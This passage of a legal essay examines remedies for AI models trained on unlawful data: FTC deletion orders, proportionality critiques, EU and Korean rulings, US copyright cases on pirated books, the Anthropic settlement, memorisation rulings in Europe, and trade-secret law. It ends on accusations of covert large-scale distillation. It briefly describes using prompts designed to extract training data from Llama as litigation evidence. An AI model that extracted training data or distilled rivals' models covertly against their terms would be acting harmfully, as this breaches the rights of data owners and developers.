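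The Everalbum order of 2021 is better documented. Everalbum made Ever, a photo storage app that about 12 million people had installed. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, between 2017 and 2019 the company extracted millions of faces from users' photos, combined them with faces from public data sets to make four new data sets, and used each to develop face recognition technology. It discarded the first two versions after testing. It used the last in the app and in a product it sold to businesses for purposes such as security and access control.

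The FTC accused Everalbum of two deceptions. A help page implied that face recognition was off until users turned it on, but for most users it was on by default and they could not turn it off. The company also told people who closed their accounts that it would delete their photos, but it kept them. The FTC did not claim that training on the photos was unlawful in itself. To train the model it sold, Everalbum used photos only from people who had turned face recognition on or agreed to it in a pop-up message, though the message mentioned only sorting photos into albums. It also left photos from closed accounts out of all four data sets, so the second deception may not have contributed to any model.

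The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* covered "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part" with biometric information from users of Everalbum's app, whether or not the company had misled each user. Everalbum had 90 days to destroy them and had to swear that it had done so. It also had to file a detailed report after a year, and the FTC could demand records and interview staff.

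In that report, the company, which had renamed itself Paravision, said it had sent the sworn statements on time. It said it now trained its models on public data sets, images of consenting employees and purchased images. The report has only one sentence about the deletion itself. The FTC published the report because a privacy group asked it to. The World Privacy Forum's *FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case* explains that people would otherwise have had to file freedom-of-information requests to read it. A sworn statement is some evidence of deletion, since lying in one is a crime, but it would not reveal a copy that the company had overlooked or show whether an old model had helped to build a new one.

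Daniel Wilf-Townsend's *The Deletion Remedy* (2025) finds similar wording in the later orders. In 2022 the FTC accused WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, of unlawfully collecting children's personal information through its weight-loss app Kurbo. The company paid a $1.5 million penalty and had to destroy any models or algorithms it had developed with the data. In 2023 the FTC obtained similar orders against Edmodo, an education company, and Ring, a camera maker owned by Amazon. Ring's order made an exception where deletion was technically infeasible.

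The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of its stores to spot suspected shoplifters. Mintz's *Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2024) summarises the FTC's complaint of December 2023, which alleged that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent false matches. As a result, staff watched innocent customers, banned them from stores or reported them to the police. Rite Aid agreed to destroy the photos and videos it had used in the system, and "any data, models, or algorithms derived in whole or in part therefrom". It also had to ask third parties that had received the images to do the same, and it accepted a five-year ban on using face recognition for surveillance.

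Avast sold software that was supposed to block online tracking while also selling records of its users' browsing. In 2024 it agreed to pay $16.5 million and to delete the models, algorithms and software based on those records. In January 2025 the FTC issued orders with similar deletion terms against two companies that traded in location data, Mobilewalla and Gravy Analytics. To check compliance with the Kurbo, Rite Aid and Avast orders, the FTC again relied largely on the companies' own sworn statements and reports.

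The most recent deletion happened without any known order. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave user photos and demographic data to Clarifai, a face recognition company in which some OkCupid executives had invested. OkCupid settled with the FTC in March 2026 and promised not to misrepresent its privacy policies. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that Clarifai then certified to the FTC that it had deleted the data, which included 3 million photos, and told a member of Congress that it had deleted any models trained on them. Clarifai did not answer Reuters' questions about how many models there were or how long they had been in use. By then the photos were twelve years old, so Clarifai may have lost very little through the deletion.

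The FTC may now be giving up model deletion as a remedy. On the day of the OkCupid settlement, Commissioner Mark Meador said that people regard deleting data and algorithms as one of "the more extreme measures", although every option remained open (Hughes and Whitford 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*). Three months before the settlement, the FTC had set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, which makes an AI writing tool, because the case unduly burdened AI innovation (Ensor and Feldman 2026, *What Businesses Offering AI Should Expect From The FTC*). The Rytr order did not involve model deletion, but the same reasoning would count against deletion orders.

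These cases are weak precedents. The companies all agreed to their orders except Cambridge Analytica, which did not contest its order. Phillips's opinion describes the clause on algorithms but gives no specific reason for it. When Wilf-Townsend wrote, no court had ruled on the remedy and the FTC had published no guidance on when to use it. The FTC also said little about the models, though most seem to have been specialised tools. It did not demand that Facebook delete its models in 2019, when it fined the company $5 billion, or that Amazon delete the models it had improved with children's voice recordings from Alexa. So nobody knows whether a court would order a developer to destroy a large general-purpose model if the developer objected.

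### From how a model was made to what it does

Before Rite Aid, the FTC had mainly accused companies of collecting or keeping data unlawfully. Its complaint against Rite Aid was about what happened in the stores. Christina Lee's *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2025) sees this as part of a wider shift. It distinguishes data-based deletion, which destroys a model because its training data was collected unlawfully, from use-based deletion, which destroys a model because its use does harm, even if it was developed lawfully. Data-based deletion has the same purpose as disgorgement and the exclusionary rule, while use-based deletion is more like a product recall.

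The Rite Aid order fits neither category well. The chain had obtained its system from another company, and the order covered models derived from the images that Rite Aid had used or collected while running it. Lee points out that these might not include the model that had misidentified customers. Rite Aid could therefore have complied by deleting only models that had harmed nobody, while its supplier continued to sell the model that misidentified customers. According to Lee, some regulators and litigants now want to destroy harmful models directly.

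The right fix depends on whether the problem is a model's origin or its use. A developer that misused photos can train an equally good model on photos it has licensed. If a model wrongly accuses shoppers, retraining it on lawful photos will not help unless the new model also makes fewer mistakes. A model trained on misused photos may be perfectly accurate, in which case there are no grounds for a recall.

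Lee considers both kinds of deletion unsuitable in many cases because so many companies can be involved between collecting the data and selling the finished product. Deletion can hurt a customer who did nothing wrong and have almost no effect on the wrongdoer. This partly describes the OkCupid case. OkCupid broke its promise to its users, but Clarifai, which the FTC did not accuse of anything, deleted its models. However, Clarifai's founder had asked for the photos, writing to OkCupid that it "must have a HUGE amount of awesome data for this".

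### The objection that deletion is out of proportion

Disgorgement is an old remedy for unjust enrichment. It requires a person who profits from a wrong to give up the profit, even if it is larger than the victim's loss. If a company earns $50,000 by misusing someone's private data, it owes the $50,000 even if that person could never have sold the data.

Courts require this remedy to be proportionate and causally linked to the wrong. The wrongdoer owes only the net profit attributable to the wrong, excluding any profit too remote from it. The claimant normally has to give the court enough evidence to reasonably estimate the amount. Massachusetts's highest court has written that the award should reflect the defendant's unjust enrichment "and no more".

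Wilf-Townsend objects to the phrase "in whole or in part" in the FTC's orders. He calls it a "no bad bytes" rule, because a single unlawful item in the training data is enough to require deleting the whole model. Nobody has to show that the item made the model more valuable or caused any harm, compare the model's value with the harm, or ask whether the developer knew about the item. Taken literally, the rule would allow OpenAI's main models to be destroyed over one unlawfully used 500-word blog post.

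If courts adopt the rule, he expects companies to avoid building useful models because they cannot check every item in a vast data set. He also expects that anyone with a small claim could threaten a developer's whole business and demand a settlement far larger than the claim was worth. The FTC might choose its cases with restraint, but private litigants have little reason to. The New York Times has already asked for the destruction of OpenAI's models under copyright law.

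He accepts that the FTC's early orders were probably proportionate, because most or all of the models' value seems to have come from the unlawful data. This is convincing for Cambridge Analytica, which had little to sell without the Facebook profiles. It is less certain for Everalbum, because the model it sold drew on public data sets and on data from users who had agreed to at least one use of face recognition.

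Defenders of the remedy also point to the value that models gain from the data. In the Everalbum case, Commissioner Rohit Chopra complained that the FTC had earlier let violators keep technologies that "derive much of their value from ill-gotten data" (quoted by Gesser, Rubin and Gressel). That is a good reason to delete a model that gets much of its value from such data, but not to delete one that gets almost none.

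Calling the remedy disgorgement also creates a legal problem. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that one of the statutory powers the FTC relies on does not let it recover money a wrongdoer has already made. Wilf-Townsend thinks model deletion survives that ruling because it transfers no money and controls only future conduct. If so, the FTC has to justify deletion mainly by the harm the model would do in future, and less by the profits the company has already made.

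### When deletion would be justified

Wilf-Townsend would keep deletion as a remedy but have courts first estimate roughly how much the model is worth and how much of that value came from the unlawful data. Deletion is usually appropriate if most of the value did. In a private lawsuit, the developer could still pay the claimant not to enforce the order. A public agency cannot easily make such a deal on behalf of thousands of victims, so it should take more care not to destroy a useful model.

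If the unlawful data contributed only a small part of the value, a court would consider three further matters:

- **Culpability.** A developer that knowingly or repeatedly broke the law has a weaker claim to leniency than one that relied on a supplier's assurances.
- **The balance of hardships.** The court compares the harm to the claimant if the model survives with the harm to the developer and the public if it does not.
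- **Narrower alternatives.** Output filters, further fine-tuning or a compulsory licence fee might deal with the harm at a lower cost. Unlearning might too, if it works.

He draws on land disputes for the balance of hardships. If a builder mistakenly puts the edge of a large building on a neighbour's plot, courts often let the building stand and make the builder pay for the strip of land. They are much less forgiving if the builder knew where the boundary was. A model trained on a few unlawful files in an otherwise lawful data set is in a similar position, provided it does the claimant little continuing harm. But if the model reveals the claimant's private information and nobody can prevent this, deletion may be justified however small the files were.

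The main reply to Wilf-Townsend is that ordering companies to delete models deters them from taking data improperly. A company usually takes data to train a model, so an order to delete only the data leaves it with most of what it wanted. Fines are hard to set when a company's whole business depends on the data, and a regulator that orders the model deleted doesn't have to calculate an amount. A fine for past conduct also doesn't stop the company from using the model.

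The reply is strongest when a regulator cannot impose a fine. Reuters reported that the FTC had no authority to impose penalties for the violations it alleged against OkCupid. If a regulator can only order a company not to mislead people again, the company keeps everything it gained, and deletion may be the only sanction that takes anything away from it.

Wilf-Townsend agrees that penalties should be higher when many offenders escape detection, but he says they must still bear some relation to the harm. Under the FTC's wording, a company that misused one photo could lose far more than a company that misused a million. The better solution to the FTC's weak powers is for Congress to authorise fines. Until it does, there is a reasonable case for deleting specialised models that depend heavily on unlawful data.

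### Two worked examples

Suppose a company trains a face recognition model entirely on photos that customers had uploaded for storage, and the model earns a profit of $10 million a year. Lawful photos would have cost $2 million and taken six months to obtain. The company therefore gained $7 million, of which $2 million was savings and $5 million was six months of early profit. If a regulator orders the company to delete the model, it has to buy lawful photos and loses six months of profit while it waits for them. That costs it the same $7 million, plus a modest amount for training the new model.

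In this case deletion takes away roughly what the company gained, and it passes the proportionality test because all the model's training data were misused. The regulator might still delay deletion if a hospital relied on the model to control access to its wards. Deletion could also be too mild. If regulators catch only one such company in four, the penalty has to exceed $28 million to deter the others.

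Suppose a developer spends $100 million training a language model on 10 trillion tokens, of which 10 million came from pirated books. That is one token in a million. At the usual rate of about 75 words per 100 tokens, the pirated text amounts to 75 books of 100,000 words each. Their proportionate share of the training cost would be $100. If the developer could have bought the books for $20 each, the piracy saved it $1,500.

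Retraining would cost the developer about $100 million, not counting lost sales. That penalty would be proportionate to a $1,500 gain only if the chance of getting caught were about one in 67,000. Yet the FTC's usual wording would require deletion here, as it would for the face recognition model. On these facts Wilf-Townsend is clearly right, and the developer should instead pay the authors a sum that reflects its gain and the chance that it would have escaped detection.

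The answer could change if the 10 million tokens were a hospital's confidential records on a rare disease. If the developer sold the model mainly to specialists in that disease, the records might account for much of its value despite their tiny share of the data. If the model could also recite a patient's history, the harm to that patient would not depend on how much other data the developer had used. A court should first order the developer to block such answers and have someone test the block. If the block fails, the case for deletion becomes strong, even for a model that cost $100 million.

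A million owners with 10 million tokens each would account for the whole training set, yet each would fail the proportionality test alone. Wilf-Townsend suggests hearing such claims together, so that a developer cannot escape a serious remedy merely because it took only a little from each owner.

### Europe and South Korea

European regulators have tied the taint more closely to the personal data that remain in a model. EU law requires a company to have a legal basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest, for processing personal data. In Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, considered three situations in which a developer trains a model without one:

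- **The same company goes on to use the model, and personal data remain in it.** Regulators have to decide case by case whether the unlawful training makes the later use unlawful. Part of the question is whether training and use have separate purposes. If the company relies on a legitimate interest for the later use, the unlawful training counts in the assessment of that interest.
- **Another company uses the model, and personal data remain in it.** That company has to make an appropriate check of whether the developer trained the model unlawfully. It should consider where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has already found a violation.
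- **The developer properly anonymises the model before anyone puts it to use.** If running the model then involves no personal data, EU data protection law does not apply to its operation, and the unlawful training does not affect later use. If a user types in new personal data, regulators judge the processing of those data separately.

A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood is insignificant that anyone could extract personal data about the people in its training set, or obtain such data through queries, even by accident. Regulators must consider all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. A developer cannot meet this standard merely by removing names from the training files.

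The FTC's usual wording would still require a developer to destroy an anonymised model, because the model came partly from unlawful data. The Board's approach makes more sense if the aim is to protect people's privacy, since a model that holds nobody's data can no longer expose them. It is a weaker deterrent, because a developer can train a model on unlawful data, anonymise the model and keep the ability. But European regulators can still punish the original violation, with fines of up to 4 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover for the most serious breaches, so it is easier for them than for the FTC to let a developer keep the model.

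The Board accepted that a regulator might order a developer to erase the unlawful part of a data set or, where that is not possible, the whole data set or the model itself, if this would be proportionate. The opinion guides national regulators but does not bind courts, so its account of a tainted model may change when someone challenges a decision based on it.

In January 2025, South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, ordered the Chinese payment company Alipay to destroy a scoring model. The commission found that Kakao Pay, a mobile payment company, had sent Alipay data on about 40 million users without their consent. Alipay had used the data to build the model for Apple, to estimate whether a customer would have enough money to cover a purchase. Many of these users did not use Kakao Pay to buy anything from Apple. The commission also fined Kakao Pay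 about 6 billion won and Apple about 2.4 billion won.

This case is much closer to the face recognition example than to the language model. Alipay had built the model to score Kakao Pay's customers, so its value depended heavily on data that Kakao Pay should not have sent. Destroying it also ended a use those customers had never agreed to. The commission fined the companies as well, so it did not have to rely on the loss of the model to punish them.

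## Court rulings on training with pirated or leaked material

The FTC has ordered companies that took data unlawfully to delete the models they trained on it. Judges in US copyright cases have instead treated acquiring material and training on it as separate acts. In June 2025, two judges ruled in cases about pirated books. They disagreed about whether downloading the books was lawful, but neither found that the piracy made the trained models unlawful.

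### Two rulings on pirated books

US judges decide whether copying is fair use by weighing the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant copied, and the effect on the work's market. The defendant is more likely to win if the use is "transformative", meaning it gives the material a new purpose instead of replacing the original.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could have bought the books it pirated but wanted to avoid what Dario Amodei called a "legal/practice/business slog". The company later grew wary of training on pirated books for legal reasons, and in 2024 it began buying and scanning millions of print copies. It still kept the pirated files, including those it had decided never to train on.

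Alsup ruled separately on each use of the books. He found that training was fair use because he thought it resembled a person reading widely and then writing something new. Authors may charge for a copy of a book, he reasoned, but not each time a reader draws on it. Scanning the purchased books was also fair use, because each scan replaced a print copy that Anthropic then destroyed. He found no such justification for the pirated library and ordered a trial on it.

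Anthropic argued that it could have borrowed the books from a library or bought them second-hand, in which case the authors would have earned nothing. Alsup rejected this argument, replying that Anthropic had done neither. The argument resembles the inevitable discovery argument that succeeded in *Nix*, the case of the murder victim's body. Anthropic later bought copies of the same books, which Alsup wrote would not absolve it of the theft but might reduce the damages.

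He went further in a passage he said he did not need for his decision, writing that pirating a book that is on sale is "inherently, irredeemably infringing", even if the copier immediately uses it for a transformative purpose and then discards it.

Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court took a different view in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025). Thirteen authors had sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. Meta had first tried to license books, and its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million. But publishers generally did not hold the rights to license books for AI training, and only one proposed a price. In spring 2023, after the question had reached Mark Zuckerberg, Meta decided to train on the pirate library LibGen. Meta dropped its licensing efforts after confirming that LibGen had most of the books it had been negotiating to license.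 In 2024 it also downloaded Anna's Archive, a compilation of several pirate libraries.

Chhabria thought it circular to argue that the downloads could not be fair use because they were piracy, since the fair use inquiry is meant to decide whether the copying was unlawful. He judged the downloads by their ultimate purpose, which was training, and found them transformative because training was. The pirate source could still matter as a sign of bad faith, though he doubted that bad faith should count for much and said that it did not "move the needle" here. It might also matter if Meta's downloads had helped other people get books without paying, but the plaintiffs had no evidence of that.

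Meta won only because the thirteen authors had offered no evidence that Llama would dilute the market for their own books. Chhabria thought that training on copyrighted works without permission would be unlawful in most cases, because a model can flood the market with competing works. For example, a reader who wants a biography of Lyndon Johnson might settle for a generated one instead of buying a lesser-known biography. Alsup had dismissed this worry, saying that teaching schoolchildren to write well also produces competing works. Chhabria replied that no schoolchild can produce countless books at almost no cost.

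The two judges therefore disagreed about both how the books were acquired and their use in training. Alsup objected to how Anthropic got the books but not to the training. To him, a model can be lawful even if its developer has to stand trial over the library behind it. Chhabria was more worried about the training. On his view, buying the books would not make it lawful to train a model that ruins the market for them. Mukherjee and Chang, by contrast, would treat unlawful sourcing as enough to taint a model.

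Chhabria's ruling on the training settled little beyond the thirteen authors' claims. It left open whether Meta had unlawfully distributed books. Meta used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that can upload pieces of a file to strangers while still downloading the rest. Meta wrote a script to prevent uploads after a download had finished, but apparently not during the download. If Meta did upload the authors' books, that would be harder to defend as part of training, because the copies other people received were not used to train Llama.

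Chhabria rejected a related claim in a second ruling two days later. US law forbids removing copyright notices from a work to conceal infringement, and the authors said that Meta had done this to their books. The Canadian copyright lawyer Barry Sookman (2025) quotes Chhabria's reason, that Meta's copying had to count as fair use. This made the training lawful, so there was no infringement to conceal.

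### What Anthropic paid and what it destroyed

Anthropic settled before the trial on its library. It agreed to pay $1.5 billion for 482,460 works, or about $3,000 each, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California gave final approval on 20 July 2026. The payment per work is four times the usual US statutory minimum of $750 for copyright infringement. The maximum for wilful infringement is $150,000 per work, which would have come to about $72 billion. Writer Beware cites a calculation that about $3,127 will remain for each claimed work after legal fees and costs. The figure is still above $3,000 because owners claimed only 91 per cent of the works. Trade book authors usually have to share this money equally with their publishers if the publishing contract is still in force.

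The class was much smaller than the library. It included only books with an ISBN or its Amazon equivalent whose owners had registered the copyright in time. Spread over all seven million pirated copies, the payment comes to about $214 a copy. If each copy would have cost $20, Anthropic paid nearly eleven times what it saved. Leaving aside the value of the time gained, a developer that expected such a bill would expect to lose money on piracy if it thought the chance of having to pay was above about one in eleven. So the settlement is a substantial deterrent, though a company that expects to earn billions from being early might still take the risk.

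The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) requires Anthropic to destroy the files it downloaded from the pirate libraries LibGen and Pirate Library Mirror, along with "any copies that originate from the torrented copies". Anthropic must do this within thirty days of the final judgment and certify the deletion in writing to the authors' lawyers. It may keep its scans of purchased books, even of the same titles. Andrews, in *What the proposed Anthropic copyright settlement could mean for AI data deletion policies*, notes that the plaintiffs counted the destruction among their "critical victories". However, the agreement exempts anything Anthropic has a legal duty to preserve. About 100 authors and publishers who left the settlement have filed their own lawsuits, and the pirated files may be evidence in them, so some copies could survive for years.

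The settlement did not affect Anthropic's models, and the court told the objector who wanted them deleted that this went beyond the settlement. Anthropic stated that it trained no commercially released model on the two libraries. The statement does not mention Books3, a third pirated collection, of 196,640 books, which Anthropic downloaded in 2021. It also does not cover models that Anthropic trained for research and never released. If a released model learned from the outputs of such a research model, the statement could still be true, because the books themselves would not be in the released model's training data. Nothing in the court's two orders shows that this happened.

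The destruction clause could also be read literally to require Anthropic to destroy the weights of a research model trained on LibGen. Alsup assumed that a trained model keeps compressed copies of the books it learned from, and if it does, those weights contain copies that originate from the pirated files. The parties almost certainly did not intend this reading, since the clause is headed "Dataset Destruction Obligations" and they are unlikely to have required the destruction of something so valuable without saying so explicitly.

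The settlement drew three appeals in August 2026. Two came from law firms that want a share of the legal fees. The third came from a class member who objects to the size of the payments and fees and to the exclusion of books with unregistered copyrights. Writer Beware does not mention any request in the appeals to delete a model. Anthropic must keep paying into the fund during an appeal, but authors may have to wait for their money. Disputes over lawyers' fees alone do not delay payments to authors, so only the class member's appeal could do so.

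### Whether the model is itself a copy

*Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* shows that training can be unlawful even if the finished product reproduces none of the copyrighted material. Ross, a start-up, built a search engine for court decisions. Thomson Reuters, whose Westlaw service does the same job, refused to license its material to a competitor. Ross instead bought training data from a company whose lawyers had written legal questions using Westlaw's headnotes, short summaries of points in a judgment. In February 2025, a federal court in Delaware found that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes and rejected its fair use defence.

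Judge Stephanos Bibas did not consider the use transformative, because Ross had used the headnotes to build a direct competitor. He stressed that Ross's system did not generate new text, and Alsup later distinguished the case on that ground. Ross's search engine showed users court decisions, not headnotes, and Bibas did not have to decide whether the trained system contained the headnotes. Ross appealed, and the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit heard argument in December 2025.

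Two European courts addressed the question more directly, a week apart, in November 2025. In London, the photo agency Getty Images had sued Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about the training itself because it could not show that any training had taken place in the United Kingdom. It then relied on a rule that an imported article counts as an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion's weights met this test because the training had involved copying its photos, whether or not the weights stored any of them.

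The High Court judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that something intangible, such as a set of weights, could be an "article". But she held that a model that has never stored or reproduced a work is not a copy of it. The ruling comes close to deciding the general question of taint, because Getty essentially argued that copying taints whatever it produces, and Smith rejected that as a reading of the statute. She gave Getty permission to appeal on this point in December 2025.

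A week after the London ruling, a regional court in Munich decided against OpenAI. GEMA, the society that collects royalties for German songwriters, had shown that ChatGPT reproduced most of the lyrics of nine well-known songs in response to simple requests. The court held that the lyrics were too long and distinctive for this to be a coincidence, so the models must contain them, even if only as numerical values spread across the weights. A German exception lets developers copy works in order to analyse them, but the court found that it does not cover a lasting copy inside the model. OpenAI could still appeal when the court gave its judgment.

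The two rulings are more consistent than their outcomes suggest, because Smith concerned a model that did not store the photos, while the Munich court found that OpenAI's models did store the lyrics. Cooper and colleagues note that some researchers distinguish memorisation from "regurgitation", a model's ability to output its training data, though most use the terms interchangeably. The Munich court in effect used regurgitation as proof of memorisation. On this approach, a model can be a copy of a famous song that appears thousands of times online, but not of an obscure novel that appeared only once in its training data.

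Regurgitation is less useful as proof when a developer filters the output. Alsup noted that software between Claude's users and the model blocked infringing text, so testing the public service could show little about what the weights held. The plaintiffs' expert in *Kadrey* could test Llama more directly. Using prompts designed to extract training data, she got the model most prone to regurgitation to produce 50 words and punctuation marks from the authors' books in 60 per cent of her tests. She agreed that it could not reproduce any significant percentage of the books. To prove that a model is a copy, an author therefore needs access to it without filters, which usually means a court order or publicly available weights.

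### The power to destroy infringing articles

Section 503 of the US Copyright Act lets a court impound copies suspected of infringing during a lawsuit. In its final judgment, the court may order the destruction "or other reasonable disposition" of copies that someone made or used in violation of the owner's rights. The section also covers plates, moulds, film negatives and other articles that can be used to reproduce such copies. Congress wrote it with printers and record pressers in mind, but the Act defines a copy broadly, as any material object from which a person can perceive or reproduce the work, directly or with the help of a machine.

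A disk that holds a model's weights could meet this definition if the model can reproduce the work. The owner would also have to show that the copy was unlawful. In *Bartz*, Alsup assumed that the weights held copies but found the training lawful, so section 503 gave him no ground to order them destroyed. In *Ross*, the training was unlawful, but the court did not find that the trained system held copies. The Munich court found both that the model held copies and that they were unlawful. If an American court made the same findings, it could consider ordering the model destroyed.

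An owner might argue instead that the model is like a printing plate, because it can produce infringing copies on request. That argument would be strong against a model that recites whole novels but weak against one that produces only fragments. A developer could respond by filtering the output, but this is less convincing if it has released the weights, because other people can then run the model without the filter.

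Even then, a judge could choose a milder remedy than destruction. A language model that has memorised nine songs has also learned from billions of pages that nobody in the case complains about. Destroying it over the songs would raise the same problem of proportion as the FTC's "in whole or in part" orders. The phrase "other reasonable disposition" may let a court require the developer to remove the songs from the model, if that is technically possible, or to hand over the weights for safekeeping.

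No US court appears to have used section 503 to order the destruction of a trained language model. The Munich court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics in its models, but it did not order destruction either. Because the court treated storing the lyrics in the weights as an infringement in itself, filtering the answers would presumably not be enough, and OpenAI might have to alter or replace any model that still holds the lyrics. German law also gives copyright owners a right to have unlawful copies destroyed, unless that would be disproportionate.

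A US court could also stop a developer from using a model by issuing an ordinary injunction, but the Supreme Court has made this harder. Since *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), an owner who wants a permanent injunction has to show irreparable harm that money cannot adequately compensate for, that the balance of hardships favours an injunction, and that an injunction would not harm the public interest. In March 2025, a judge in the same district as Alsup and Chhabria refused to bar Anthropic from training on music publishers' lyrics while their lawsuit continued, because the publishers had not shown irreparable harm.

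### Leaked source code and trade secrets

Copyright protects the wording of a text or program but not the ideas in it. A company whose confidential source code has leaked may care much more about the ideas, such as a method that makes its database faster than its rivals'. It can rely on trade secret law, which protects valuable information that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. Fair use is not a defence to a trade secret claim, and a model that outputs the method in entirely new code still reveals the secret.

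Trade secret law depends more than copyright law on how information was acquired, so two companies can have the same knowledge but only one may be allowed to use it. A company may use a competitor's secret if it works the secret out independently, or if it buys the competitor's product and takes it apart. It may not get the secret by "improper means", which the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 defines to include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage and breach of a duty of secrecy. Conduct can be improper even if it breaks no other law. In *DuPont v. Christopher* (1970), a federal appeals court held that it was improper to photograph a half-built chemical plant from an aeroplane to learn a secret process.

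A developer is also liable for using a trade secret that somebody else stole if it knew or had reason to know of the theft. Suppose a contractor leaks a database company's source code to a private forum, and an AI developer downloads it to train a coding model. If the files are marked confidential, the developer has reason to know that they were stolen, and it is probably liable even if the model never repeats a line of them. If the code was already widely available online, it may no longer be a trade secret. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), a California appeals court refused to bar a man from posting a program for decrypting DVDs, partly because the program had spread so widely before the lawsuit. This reasoning helps people who find leaked material after it has spread, but the person who leaked it remains liable.

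Once the owner of a trade secret tells an innocent developer that the secret was stolen, further use of it can be unlawful. In exceptional cases, US trade secret law lets a court allow the use to continue in return for a reasonable royalty, for instance where the developer spent heavily on training before it had any reason to suspect a problem. This resembles the good-faith exception to the exclusionary rule, except that the developer has to pay.

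Judges often limit the remedy to the thief's head start. In *Winston Research v. 3M* (1965), former 3M employees used the company's secrets to build a precision tape recorder that competed with its own. 3M wanted a permanent ban. The court of appeals upheld a two-year ban, roughly the time a competent competitor would have needed to develop such a machine lawfully after 3M's went on sale. The court reasoned that a permanent ban would leave the former employees worse off than competitors who had never known the secrets, and would give 3M no protection that it would have had without the theft.

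A court could apply this to the coding model. Suppose the database went on sale in January and engineers could have worked out its method in ten months by taking the product apart. In March the developer released a model that could already use the method, eight months before anyone could have learned it lawfully. A head-start order would bar the developer from offering that ability for eight months, or make it pay what those months were worth. If the trial ended three years later, a ban would probably serve little purpose, leaving the court to order payment. This remedy fits the idea of inevitable discovery better than copyright law does, because it depends on when the developer could have got the ability lawfully.

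However, unlike a tape recorder, a model can reveal a secret method to any user who asks for it. If that happens, the method may stop being secret within days, and no later ban or payment can undo the loss. A court therefore has good reason to issue a quick temporary order that blocks the relevant answers, or suspends the model if the block fails. The case for keeping the model offline afterwards is weaker, especially if the leaked code was a small part of its training. Courts let employees who change jobs take their general skills with them but not their former employer's secrets. By analogy, the developer could keep a coding model that had become slightly better at programming in general, as long as it did not reveal or apply the secret method.

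No court appears to have ruled yet on what should happen to a model trained on stolen source code. In September 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that engineers OpenAI had recruited took xAI's source code with them. A federal judge dismissed the complaint in February 2026 because xAI had alleged too little about what OpenAI itself had done. Proof that an employee took files is not enough to show that the new employer used them. The judge allowed xAI to revise its complaint.

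In the closest decided case, engineers who left Motorola for the Chinese company Hytera took thousands of confidential files, including source code, which Hytera used to build competing two-way radios. A jury awarded Motorola $764.6 million in 2020, which the courts later reduced. The trial judge made Hytera pay royalties on the radios but refused to ban them permanently, and in 2024 a federal appeals court told the trial court to reconsider that refusal. Hytera could at least try to replace the stolen code line by line, but nobody can do that with a model's weights.

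### Whether payment cures the taint

Developers can argue that the models in *Bartz* needed no remedy. Alsup held that the training was lawful, and the only wrong he found was acquiring and keeping the library. Anthropic has now paid far more for the books than they would have cost in a shop. Developers can also cite Chhabria, who thinks most unlicensed training is unlawful. He wrote that a company that loses on fair use often just has to pay for a licence, and must stop only if it is unable or unwilling to pay. If even he expects the dispute to end in payment, destroying models looks excessive.

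Authors can reply that compensation for a past wrong is not permission for future use. Lieff Cabraser's *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025), a summary by one of the firms that represented them, stresses that the settlement gives Anthropic no licence for future training. The settlement releases claims about Anthropic's past copying and training, up to 25 August 2025, but none about what the models produce. For authors who would refuse any licence, the payment amounts to a fee for one they never offered. The high rate of claims for payment does not show that authors consented, since someone may accept money for a wrong without approving of it, and owners of 1,802 works declined the money.

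The authors' point about refusal is serious, but on Alsup's reasoning it supports their case less than they need. If training on a lawfully bought book is fair use, an author has no right to refuse it, and the only thing Anthropic took without permission was a copy of the book, for which money is a reasonable remedy. On Chhabria's reasoning, the author may well have a right to refuse, because the model competes with the book for as long as people use the model. A single payment for past copying would not cover that continuing harm, though a continuing royalty might. Money is an even poorer substitute when the material is confidential, because the owner of a secret usually wants to keep it from competitors rather than sell it to them.

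Whether a model is a copy of the books it was trained on also affects how much protection a settlement gives its developer. A developer duplicates a model's weights whenever it installs them on another server. If the weights contain a book, each installation after August 2025 is arguably a new reproduction, which the *Bartz* settlement does not release, and the developer would need fair use or a licence to defend it. If the weights don't contain the book, running an old model makes no new copy of it, and the author would have to object to something the model produces. No US appeals court had ruled on this when Anthropic settled, so neither side could know exactly how much protection Anthropic was getting for its $1.5 billion.

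## Reports of models trained on a rival's outputs

Anthropic, the defendant in the case about pirated books, is the chief accuser in the dispute over distillation, which means training a student model on a teacher model's answers. No court appears to have ruled on the accusations against Chinese companies, so the public has to judge them mostly from statements by the American companies and by two governments that have taken sides.

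### The American agencies' advisory

The fullest official account is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory that the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published on 8 September. They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also called Zhipu) of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and say the Chinese government was probably aware of it. The agencies call distillation itself "legitimate and useful", but object that these companies did it covertly, against the American companies' terms, and on such a scale that it became the core of their development work.

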